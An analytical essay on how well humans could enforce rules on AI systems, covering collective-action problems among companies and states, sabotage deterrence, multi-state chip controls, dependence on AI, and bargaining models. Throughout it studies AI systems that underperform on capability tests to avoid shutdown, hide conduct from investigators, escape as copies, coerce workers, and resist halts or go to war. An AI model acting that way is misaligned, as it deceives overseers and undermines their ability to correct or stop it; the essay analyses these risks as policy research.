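At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed, with no African rulers present, on rules for claiming African coasts, including a duty to notify one another. In 1898, British and French expeditions confronted each other at Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, and the two governments came close to war before agreeing on a boundary. By the time rivalry among the European powers contributed to a world war in 1914, Ethiopia and Liberia were the only generally recognised independent states left in Africa.

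African rulers had held land, commanded armies and controlled trade with the interior. Steamships and quinine, a drug against malaria, allowed Europeans to travel inland with less African help, and modern guns made conquest cheaper. Humans would similarly lose leverage over AI systems that came to depend on them less. But European states brought weapons and industry that Africans had never controlled, while AI systems still run on chips and electricity that humans supply. The European powers could also rely on long-established diplomatic practices, which AI systems might lack.

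Ethiopia used the same European rivalry to stay independent. Emperor Menelik II bought weapons from several powers, including Italy, and his army defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Playing the powers against one another helped him get weapons, but he still needed an army that could win. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas. Britain and France, which wanted Italy's help against Germany, supported only limited sanctions, and Italy took the capital the following year.

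## Do competition between companies and states, and dependence on AI, weaken enforcement?

Human control over AI has the same weakness as the 1935 sanctions against Italy, which failed partly because the countries imposing them had other interests to protect. Enforcement is split among many parties. Most of the chips and model weights belong to companies that compete for customers, and the states that govern those companies compete for power. Each company and state also runs some of the AI systems it might have to punish.

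### The owner pays and its rivals gain

Suppose three companies run AI systems of similar quality, and one finds signs that its system has been hiding some of its actions. Switching the system off for a month would cost the company $500 million, because customers would move to the other two. Leaving it on carries a 5 percent chance of an accident that does $20 billion of damage, or $1 billion on average. If the company expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, leaving the system on costs it $100 million on average, so it does that rather than lose $500 million.

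Economists call this a collective-action problem. All three companies would be safer if each punished its own defecting systems, but each earns more by leaving its own system on. If one company shut its system off, the other two would collect most of the $500 million, so that portion would not be a loss to society.

Courts could narrow the gap by making companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In the example, the company would switch the system off only if it expected to bear at least half of the damage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with every AI law. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doubts that liability is enough. One reason for doubt is that a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest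 for the largest disasters.

Competition might also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial rivalry can cause a "race to the bottom" but also describes a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. thezvi likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, which encourages others to race too.

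Reputation gives companies the most reason to adopt practices that outsiders can observe, such as publishing a risk assessment. Recruits and customers can't see a manager's decision not to investigate a suspicious log, so competing with rivals on safety gives the company little reason to investigate.

### Who has leverage when AI systems can choose their suppliers?

Suppliers of chips, data centres and labour have a similar problem. Under Mohseni's Proposition 8, if AI systems can buy an input they need from any of several identical human groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the systems need the input.

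Suppose an AI system would lose output worth 20 if nobody maintained its chips, and maintaining them costs a company 2. A company with no competitor could charge almost 20. If a second company offers the same service, the auction for human help runs in reverse, and the two companies undercut each other until the price is close to 2. The system depends on human maintenance as much as before, but neither company can use that dependence to make it obey a rule.

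Sanctions fail in the same way. A cloud company that cuts off a defecting system loses a customer, and the system moves to another cloud. To have leverage, humans need a chokepoint, an input that AI systems can get from only one supplier or one united group. Advanced chips come closer to this than electricity or labour, because few companies can make them.

A chokepoint protects whoever holds it. In an example Mohseni computed, a small elite controls the computing that an AI depends on, and stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, even if the AI cares nothing for humans. If everyone else also has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict, they need the AI to care about them a great deal, and much sooner. Mohseni compares this to the finding that governments that rely little on taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The owner of the chokepoint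 could punish AI systems that harmed the owner and overlook harm to everyone else.

The proposition understates a single supplier's power to impose short interruptions, because it assumes that suppliers are identical and that customers can switch between them without expense or delay. A large AI system needs time and spare chips to move, so a single cloud company can still cause it a temporary loss. The company can also delete any copies of the system on its own machines. But a lasting sanction requires the other suppliers to refuse the system too, and each of them could profit by accepting it as a customer.

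### Attempts to slow down together

In 2026 the leading American developers discussed slowing down, which requires much the same willingness to lose ground to competitors as switching off a system. Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June, applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, argues that Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse.

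In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Within a week, chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that company leaders' public support for a slowdown was an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

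Antitrust law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less, and a joint slowdown can look like such an agreement. The suit's claims are so far only allegations, but the risk of such suits gives company lawyers a reason to discourage joint action. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for its *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

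A company can avoid the legal problem by acting alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted at least six more weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

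Delaying Anthropic's training run will probably do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of the postponement as two to three days, though Lifland thinks the forecasting group's model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic continues its research during the delay, so it can start the run with better methods and recover most of the lost time.

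Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more. In the group's model, if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law that would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. On generous assumptions, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a rule on how companies use their models would delay automation more than a one-off postponement would.

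It is hard to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but the blog Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason. The blog also notes that no outsider can check when training would otherwise have begun. In its filing to go public, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow it relative to its competitors. There is better evidence that a delay earlier in the year set the company back. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up much of a several-month lead.

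On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers could raise the limits as safeguards improved, but would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether people can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

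OpenAI presented common standards as an answer to the collective-action problem. It had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety work, and said the pause had hurt it competitively. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and Brockman want many companies to succeed and to compete under shared safety rules. Under a shared limit, a cautious company would no longer lose ground to a careless one, as long as the careless one obeyed. But OpenAI asked other developers for a voluntary commitment, which leaves open who would punish a developer that broke it.

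A government could fill that role, and companies that obey a law are not conspiring with their competitors. Amodei proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside each company with about as much access as employees have. He would also let the government block both the release of a dangerous model and its use inside the company. Lifland expects many disputed judgements but supports this power because he trusts companies even less to weigh risks to the public against their own profits. thezvi supports the assessments and testing but worries that an unwilling company could comply in form only. He adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet given evaluators the full access they promised.

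No domestic law would bind developers abroad. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He would have American developers pause first to show that the offer was serious. If negotiations failed, he would have them resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

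### Sabotage as a substitute for agreement

States might restrain one another without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that if one state built a superintelligence and kept control of it, that state could dominate the others, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Either way, rival states would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

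Sabotage could escalate in steps, starting with spies reading a developer's messages. Hackers or insiders could then secretly spoil a training run or make its chips fail more often. If that was not enough, a state could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then use missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would struggle to protect itself. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build and would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

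They want states to make this standoff safer by explaining in advance how they would respond, putting large data centres far from cities, and accepting inspections to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. They also suggest joint off-switches. They expect the standoff to buy time but do not think it should last for decades.

MAIM appeals to an enforcer because the party that punishes does not own the system it destroys. A company that switches off its own system loses revenue, and its government may lose a strategic advantage, but a rival state that disables it loses neither.

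Critics doubt that the threat behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) argues that states may be unable to see the progress that is supposed to trigger an attack. A state that counts chips and data centres can miss an advance in algorithms, and a state that misreads harmless activity may attack without cause. The RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation against a state that has already attacked, while MAIM requires a state to strike first at something its rival is still building. That looks more like preventive war, and the state under attack might respond as if it were.

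Sabotage may also do too little harm to deter a state from seeking dominance. Suppose a state values the present balance of power at 10, dominance at 100, and its position after a sabotaged project at 5. Under the deterrence condition that applies to AI systems, its rivals would have to stop about 95 percent of such projects to discourage it from trying. If the state could repair the damage and end up no worse off than before, trying would be no worse than holding back, even if sabotage were certain.

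MAIM also would not give AI systems a reason to behave, because rival states would attack a project for being powerful, whether or not its AI had broken any rule. A well-behaved system would be in as much danger as a misaligned one. And an attack on a training centre would not remove a finished model already running elsewhere.

### Chips that need several states' permission

States could also build mutual restraint into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor all data entering or leaving the AI chip. The guarantee processor could prove to outsiders that the owner had kept a promise, for example that a training run had stayed below a certain size, without revealing how the model worked. It could also block forbidden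 computations. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an arrangement in which several major states share control of these devices. The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if all the states have signed them cryptographically. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, and a chip whose rules have expired locks itself. Without other provisions, one state could therefore stop every such chip in the world by refusing to sign the next update.

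This mutual veto would let a state stop its rival's chips even if the rival objected, but it would also let any one state coerce the rest by threatening to use its veto. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a majority of the states extend the existing rules when they cannot all agree on new ones. For a separate system of operating licences, they suggest that a licence from any one of the major states could be enough, so chips would be disabled only if all of those states withheld a licence.

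The choice between these arrangements has a large effect. Suppose three states share control, and each would independently refuse to sign in 70 percent of real emergencies and 5 percent of false alarms.

| Signatures needed to keep chips running | Chance that chips stop in a real emergency | Chance that chips stop in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 97% | 14% |
| Any two | 78% | 0.7% |
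| Any one | 34% | 0.01% |

If all three states must sign to keep the chips running, the chips almost always stop when they should, but they also stop in about one in seven false alarms. If one signature is enough, a single state can protect a defecting system that it finds useful. Real states would share information and pressure one another rather than decide independently, but they would face the same trade-off.

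False alarms would do less harm if the veto covered only some chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might apply the veto to chips for AI research and give chips that run existing services a fixed set of basic permissions. A state could then stop the development of new models without shutting down services that hospitals rely on. But the veto would be less effective against a dangerous model already in service.

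A state that secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign updates for everyone else and become the only state with unrestricted computing power. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think states might do better with chips that only report violations. If one state broke the agreement, the others could then respond immediately, without first having to unlock their own chips.

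They also calculate when rival states would keep such an agreement. In a simplified version of their model, the present balance of power is worth 1 to each state and winning an AI race is worth 1.5, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. A state that breaks the agreement first has a 75 percent chance of winning if no catastrophe happens. Breaking the agreement is worth 1.125 times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so a state does better to keep the agreement if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above about 11 percent. If winning were worth 3, the risk would have to be above about 56 percent. Leaders who expect victory to bring lasting dominance would therefore be much harder to hold to an agreement.

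Most of this technology was only a design when Petrie and colleagues described it in April 2025. Some chips could already encrypt their work and prove how they were configured, but not yet for jobs that ran across several AI chips. There was no standard for tamper-proofing AI chips, and the researchers expected strong physical security and reliable verification methods to take several years to develop. They were also unsure whether engineers could write rules that separate dangerous computations from harmless ones, because harm often depends on what someone does with the result.

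States would then have to trust the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged chips. Governments would also have to track the powerful chips that already exist without these controls, and any country able to make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing more chips without them.

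### Do rival states make willing enforcers?

Rivalry gives states a reason to watch one another's AI projects and expose the dangerous ones, a check that would be missing if there were only one AI power. A government that would forgive its own developer's mistakes would not forgive a foreign competitor's. Its intelligence agencies may notice an AI system's defection that the owner has missed or concealed, and it can threaten trade restrictions or sabotage if the owner does nothing.

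But rivalry also makes each state more willing to take risks with its own systems. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a 10 percent or higher chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. They contrast this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A state that accepts such high risks is unlikely to shut down its best system because of an ambiguous warning, particularly if the warning comes from a rival that would gain from the shutdown.

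A rival state might also shelter a defecting system, such as a copy that has escaped from an American company, in order to study or use it. To remove an escaped system, states would need to share evidence and search their own data centres. Sabotage makes both harder because each side has to hide its systems from the other. The officials in RAND's exercise faced this problem when they needed China's help but also suspected China of the attack.

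State rivalry is therefore more useful against a large, visible foreign project than against an AI system that has spread across borders. Governments can improve their chances against such a system while remaining rivals. Amodei welcomed the steps the White House took in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can't punish anyone, but it can help two governments that distrust each other recognise that they have the same problem.

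### When punishing a system hurts the punisher

Even a united enforcer may hesitate to punish an AI system it cannot do without. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how companies and governments could become this dependent without any AI system resisting them. A company that lets AI make its decisions works faster than its competitors, so the competitors do the same. The work becomes too fast and complex for people to follow, and employees lose the skills they would need to take it back. An army might be unable to give up its AI systems, even with a working off switch, because it would lose to an army that had kept them.

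AI developers are already in an early form of this position. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. If Anthropic suspected Claude of hiding flaws in the company's software, suspending Claude would leave engineers to look for them without the system that writes most of the new code.

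These figures overstate the loss. Engineers who went back to their 2024 pace would write about 2 percent as much code as they do now, but the amount of code is a poor measure of useful work. They could also use an earlier version of Claude, if they trusted it, or another company's model. The 14-day waiting period gives Anthropic's researchers a little practice for such a suspension, because they have to do some of their work without the newest model.

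An accident in July 2024 shows what can happen when many organisations lose the same software at once. The security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, including about $1.9 billion in health care. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

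This was a failure of ordinary software, and broken computers are worse than a missing AI service. The comparison is still useful because an emergency order to stop a widely used model would give customers as little warning. An official who expected losses on that scale would want strong evidence before giving the order, and a defecting system could use the delay to spread. Customers would also plead with officials to keep the system running, so it wouldn't need to threaten anyone.

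Customers can object to losing a model even when they have an alternative. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. So many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Nobody had accused GPT-4o of defecting, and a serious danger might have changed the users' minds. But the episode shows that a company may restore a model because people are attached to it, as well as because they need it.

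### Making punishment affordable

An organization can depend on AI without depending on a single AI system. Suppose a hospital loses $1 million a day without the system that schedules its staff and operations. A 30-day suspension would cost it $30 million. If it could switch after two days to a rival system that prevented 80 percent of the daily loss, the suspension would cost $7.6 million. A cheaper suspension is easier to order on incomplete evidence, so the enforcer could act earlier.

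Rival systems would also need enough spare computing power to take on the suspended system's customers. If the suspended system served 40 percent of all customers and its competitors were already using 90 percent of their capacity, they could take on only one in six of its customers. If they were using 60 percent, they could take on all of them. Companies have little reason to leave expensive chips idle in case a competitor has to shut down, so a government might have to pay for a reserve or require suppliers to drop less urgent work, such as advertising, to serve hospitals in an emergency.

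Rivalry among AI suppliers strengthens the enforcer here. Mohseni's Proposition 8 implies that humans have little leverage when AI systems can replace one human supplier with another. By the same logic, an AI system's usefulness can't protect it when its customers can switch to several others. The short program that lets an agent switch to another company's model after a shutdown could also let a hospital switch when its supplier loses a model.

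But the easier it is for customers to leave, the more the owner loses by switching off its own system. In the example of the three companies, good substitutes make punishment easier for a government by keeping the harm to the public small, but they are also why the owner loses $500 million. This is a strong argument for letting someone other than the owner order a suspension. A government could also require customers to return once investigators had cleared the system, or compensate the owner for a false alarm, so that the owner had less reason to hide its suspicions.

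Substitutes help only if they are unlikely to fail in the same way. Two products that run on the same model would have to stop together, and models from different developers may share a flaw if their training methods were similar. A hospital could keep an open-weight model on its own machines as a reserve. No foreign government or bankrupt supplier could withdraw it, but it would be less capable, and the hospital would have to maintain its safeguards. For the most urgent work, the safest reserve may be staff who still practise doing it without AI.

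## How long can human enforcement power last as capabilities grow?

Human power over AI systems depends on several abilities, which humans could lose at different times. Punishing a particular system requires noticing what it has done and reaching the machines it runs on, while cutting off AI systems in general requires only control over something they all use, such as new chips.

Suppose AI systems learned to hide their conduct from human investigators in 2028, to keep copies running beyond human reach in 2030, and to make their own chips in 2040. Humans could still impose sanctions between 2028 and 2040, but more and more of these would fall on guilty and innocent systems alike. These abilities could also arrive in a different order. If researchers learned to read neural networks well while robots spread quickly, humans might detect every defection but have little left to withhold as punishment.

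### How fast are AI systems improving?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR (2026), the longest time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months for another year, it would grow tenfold, to nearly seven working weeks. At the old pace, it would grow to a little over two.

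Time horizons don't measure how well a system can evade enforcement. The tasks mostly involve software and have answers that a program can check. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its original tasks differ from real work. None of those tasks involved other agents, and very few punished mistakes. A system hiding from investigators faces opponents who adapt, and a single mistake can expose it. With a 90 percent chance of getting through each step of a plan unnoticed, it would get through ten steps only 35 percent of the time.

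However, many copies could try. If a plan works 3 percent of the time, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed. Humans would probably notice some of the failures, but that would help only if they reacted before another copy succeeded.

Doublings also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That easier stretch can't explain the recent pace, though, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

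Progress looks slower in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one. Their time horizon on this work was probably around three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure of 27 hours.

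Despite the ninefold gap, the shorter horizon would reach 27 hours in less than a year if it also doubled every 3.6 months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap is widening. If so, the delay would be longer.

The AI abilities that threaten an enforcer may not all improve at the same speed. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Hacking is easy to verify because an attack either opens the system or doesn't, while guessing what an investigator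 suspects takes more judgement. AI systems may therefore become able to break into computers well before they can reliably deceive the people looking for them.

Capabilities could start to grow faster. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

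### When a capable system gains by looking weak

Capability tests are useful only if AI systems perform as well as they can. Mohseni's Proposition 6 describes a situation in which they would not, because humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. A highly capable system that showed what it could do would lose V, the value of everything it could gain by continuing. If it underperformed on purpose, evaluators would catch it with probability η, so it would keep (1 − η)V on average. The system gains by underperforming if its other losses from doing so are less than (1 − η)V.

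If V, the value to a system of hiding its abilities without being caught, is 100 and evaluators catch 70 percent of systems that hide, then hiding is worth 30 on average. If evaluators caught 95 percent, hiding would be worth 5, and even a small drawback to hiding might then be enough to make the system perform honestly.

Humans must also be willing to believe a weak result. If one system in ten is highly capable and all of those hide their capabilities, a system that looks weak still has a 90 percent chance of being weak, so humans may let it continue. If most systems were highly capable, a weak score would no longer reassure them. Mohseni shows that as long as highly capable systems are not too common, all of them hide in every equilibrium where systems don't choose at random.

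Aligned AI systems also have a reason to hide from human testers. A system whose goal is to cure diseases could not pursue it if humans halted the system, and the same is true of a system whose goal is to seize power. Catching a system hiding therefore doesn't reveal whether it is misaligned, so the tests fail to identify the misaligned systems they were meant to find.

The result is less convincing for a system that accepts human decisions about whether it should run, since such a system would place little value on continuing to run against human wishes. Training a system to be honest might also make hiding less worthwhile for it. Mohseni cites research in which people got language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests, but this shows that models can do so, not that they would choose to.

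Mohseni recommends against deciding whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone. A developer could, for example, let a highly capable system keep running under tighter restrictions. If the system valued restricted work at 40 and hiding its ability at 30, it would do better to show its ability. Humans would have to accept the risk of running a system they would rather have stopped, but they would at least know how capable it was.

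### What AI systems still need from people

Mohseni's leverage formula counts what an AI would lose without human help, so it matters how soon AI systems could do without that help. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, uses a demanding test for this in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026). She asks when AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Without human workers, AI systems would have to keep power stations running and repair the buildings and chips they depend on. To grow, they would also need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. Robots would have to do all the physical work, including making and repairing other robots. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that this might be possible within five years and was more likely than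 not within ten. She assumes that companies will automate each step soon after AI can handle it, and that regulation and physical bottlenecks will add no more than a couple of years.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, expects it to take much longer. In the conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), he gave less than a 10 percent chance that AI would stop needing humans within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

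Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good enough brains, so better AI could make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Robots can dance, but they struggle to pick up an object without crushing it because they lack the touch sensors and fine control of a human hand. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week also has to go back to the factory, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal many of its own injuries.

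They also disagree about how many robots AI systems would need. Cotra speaks of millions, while Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. If factories made 10,000 suitable robots this year, doubled their output every year and never lost a robot, they would have made 10 million after ten years, 100 million after 14 and a billion after 17. If each robot lasted only a week, it would take about 20 years to have 100 million working at once. Cotra's forecast is therefore plausible if a few million robots are enough and today's models are already nearly suitable. If either assumption is wrong, ten years looks too short.

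Lee also doubts that AI systems would have all the knowledge they needed. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much depends on what particular workers know about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on those workers' tasks by then, because expanding chip production is so profitable. An AI might also learn missing knowledge by trial and error.

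Lee's best evidence is the slow spread of robots that already worked. Six years after he reported on delivery robots that seemed ready to appear everywhere, they were still uncommon. But chip production earns far more money than delivering lunch, so the comparison probably exaggerates how long robots would take to spread there. His other argument is stronger. For most jobs, he expects companies to buy cheap specialised machines that do 95 to 99 percent of the work and to hire a person for the rest. AI systems could then depend on people for a long time, even if people did very little of the work.

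Cotra mentions that superintelligent systems might not need humanoid robots, because they could direct laboratory research towards tiny machines that copy themselves, perhaps using biological parts. Lee thinks this might take decades to develop. Neither has much evidence, since nobody has observed how quickly a superintelligence could invent such a technology.

### AI systems could control people they still need

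AI systems could need people without having to obey them. Slave owners depended on the labour of the people they enslaved, but this gave enslaved people little power as long as the owners could punish them for refusing to work. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while they still needed people for essential physical tasks. Humans could therefore lose their enforcement power long before AI systems stop needing their physical labour.

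Pay may be enough to get people to do an AI's physical work, since they already maintain power lines and data centres for wages. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and do as they are told, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people would refuse, but such an arrangement might begin as an ordinary way to improve productivity. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes manual workers carrying phones with cameras and microphones so that AI can advise each of them in real time. Once AI can guide an untrained person through a repair, a strike by trained technicians is much less of a threat.

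The number of people needed to sustain AI systems affects how easily those systems could pay or coerce them. Cotra guesses that today's systems need tens of millions. If the number were 30 million and halved every year, it would still be about 30,000 after ten years. She warns that once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could make a takeover possible. Tens of millions of workers would be harder to threaten, although AI could help to watch them. They could work slowly, make deliberate mistakes or leave, particularly if police and courts still protected them.

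Refusing to work also takes time to have an effect. If technicians stopped replacing broken chips and 10 percent of the working chips failed each year, 59 percent would still work after five years. Power station operators could cause disruption much sooner, but it would mostly harm other people. Withholding labour is therefore more effective against an AI system with plans for the next decade than against one trying to seize power this week.

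### Why a shift in power could lead to war

Political scientists have a standard explanation for why countries sometimes fight even when both would lose by it. Simon Goldstein, Salib's co-author, applies it to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein). He considers systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours, again leaving out any that could defeat humans with almost no losses.

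Suppose humans and an AI are dividing resources worth 100. Humans have a 70 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side 10. On average, fighting would leave humans with 60 and the AI with 20. Any peaceful division that gives humans between 60 and 80 is better for both.

War can still break out if the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 60 percent, it expects to get 50 by fighting. Humans still expect to get 60, so no division of 100 will satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and humans and AI systems may interpret the same evidence differently. Disagreement would be even more likely if a system had hidden its strength to avoid a shutdown.

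A change in power can cause war even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose there are resources worth 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year, and the winner of a war this year takes both. Humans expect 130 from fighting now (a 70 percent chance of winning 200, minus 10 lost in the fighting). By next year the AI's chance of winning will have risen to 90 percent. It could then expect 80 from a war, so it would leave humans no more than 20. Even if the AI gave humans everything this year, they would get only 120 in total, so they would do better to fight now.

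A binding promise would prevent this war. If the AI could guarantee humans 70 this year and 65 next year, humans would get 135 in total and the AI would get 65, which is more than the 50 it could expect from fighting now. But humans know that next year the AI would be strong enough to demand a better deal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Goldstein expects it to be severe with AI because capabilities keep growing, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AI systems may speed up their own development.

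Goldstein also thinks such a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities or respect a border because both sides have them, but an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory. He suggests that humans could create some common ground by giving AI systems territory or a part in democratic politics. This might make war less likely, but an AI with its own territory could run machines there that no human could switch off, which would leave humans with less power to enforce rules.

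### Strike now, or wait?

Humans can also respond to a shift in power by halting AI development. In Mohseni's Proposition 5, humans and an AI first agree on a division. Humans can then halt development and keep that division. If they continue, the AI becomes more capable and more independent, and the two sides bargain again.

Suppose humans now get 40 and the AI gets 10. Further development would raise the total to 200, but it would leave humans with so little leverage that they would get only 20. They therefore halt development and keep 40. Both sides would be better off continuing if humans got 60 and the AI got 140, but the AI can't bind itself to those terms. Mohseni proves that if it could, humans would halt only when no later agreement was better for both sides. A sufficiently aligned AI wouldn't need to bind itself, because it would leave humans enough anyway.

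The model assumes that a halt lasts and that humans act together. Neither is likely when companies and states compete. Humans must also know when to halt, and they may not, for the reasons given in Proposition 6.

Officials who wait too long may have to choose between a risky shutdown now and an unreliable one later. Suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance that an important system is misaligned. Shutting it down would cause 10 units of harm, and a misaligned system that survived would cause 200. In a year they will know for certain whether it is misaligned, but a shutdown will then fail half the time. The expected harm from waiting is 22 units (0.2 × (10 + 0.5 × 200)), so they should shut the system down now, even though it is probably harmless. If next year's shutdown would fail only 10 percent of the time, the expected harm from waiting would be 6 units, and they could gather more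 evidence first. Officials who trust their ability to act later can therefore wait longer before shutting down a system that may be harmless.

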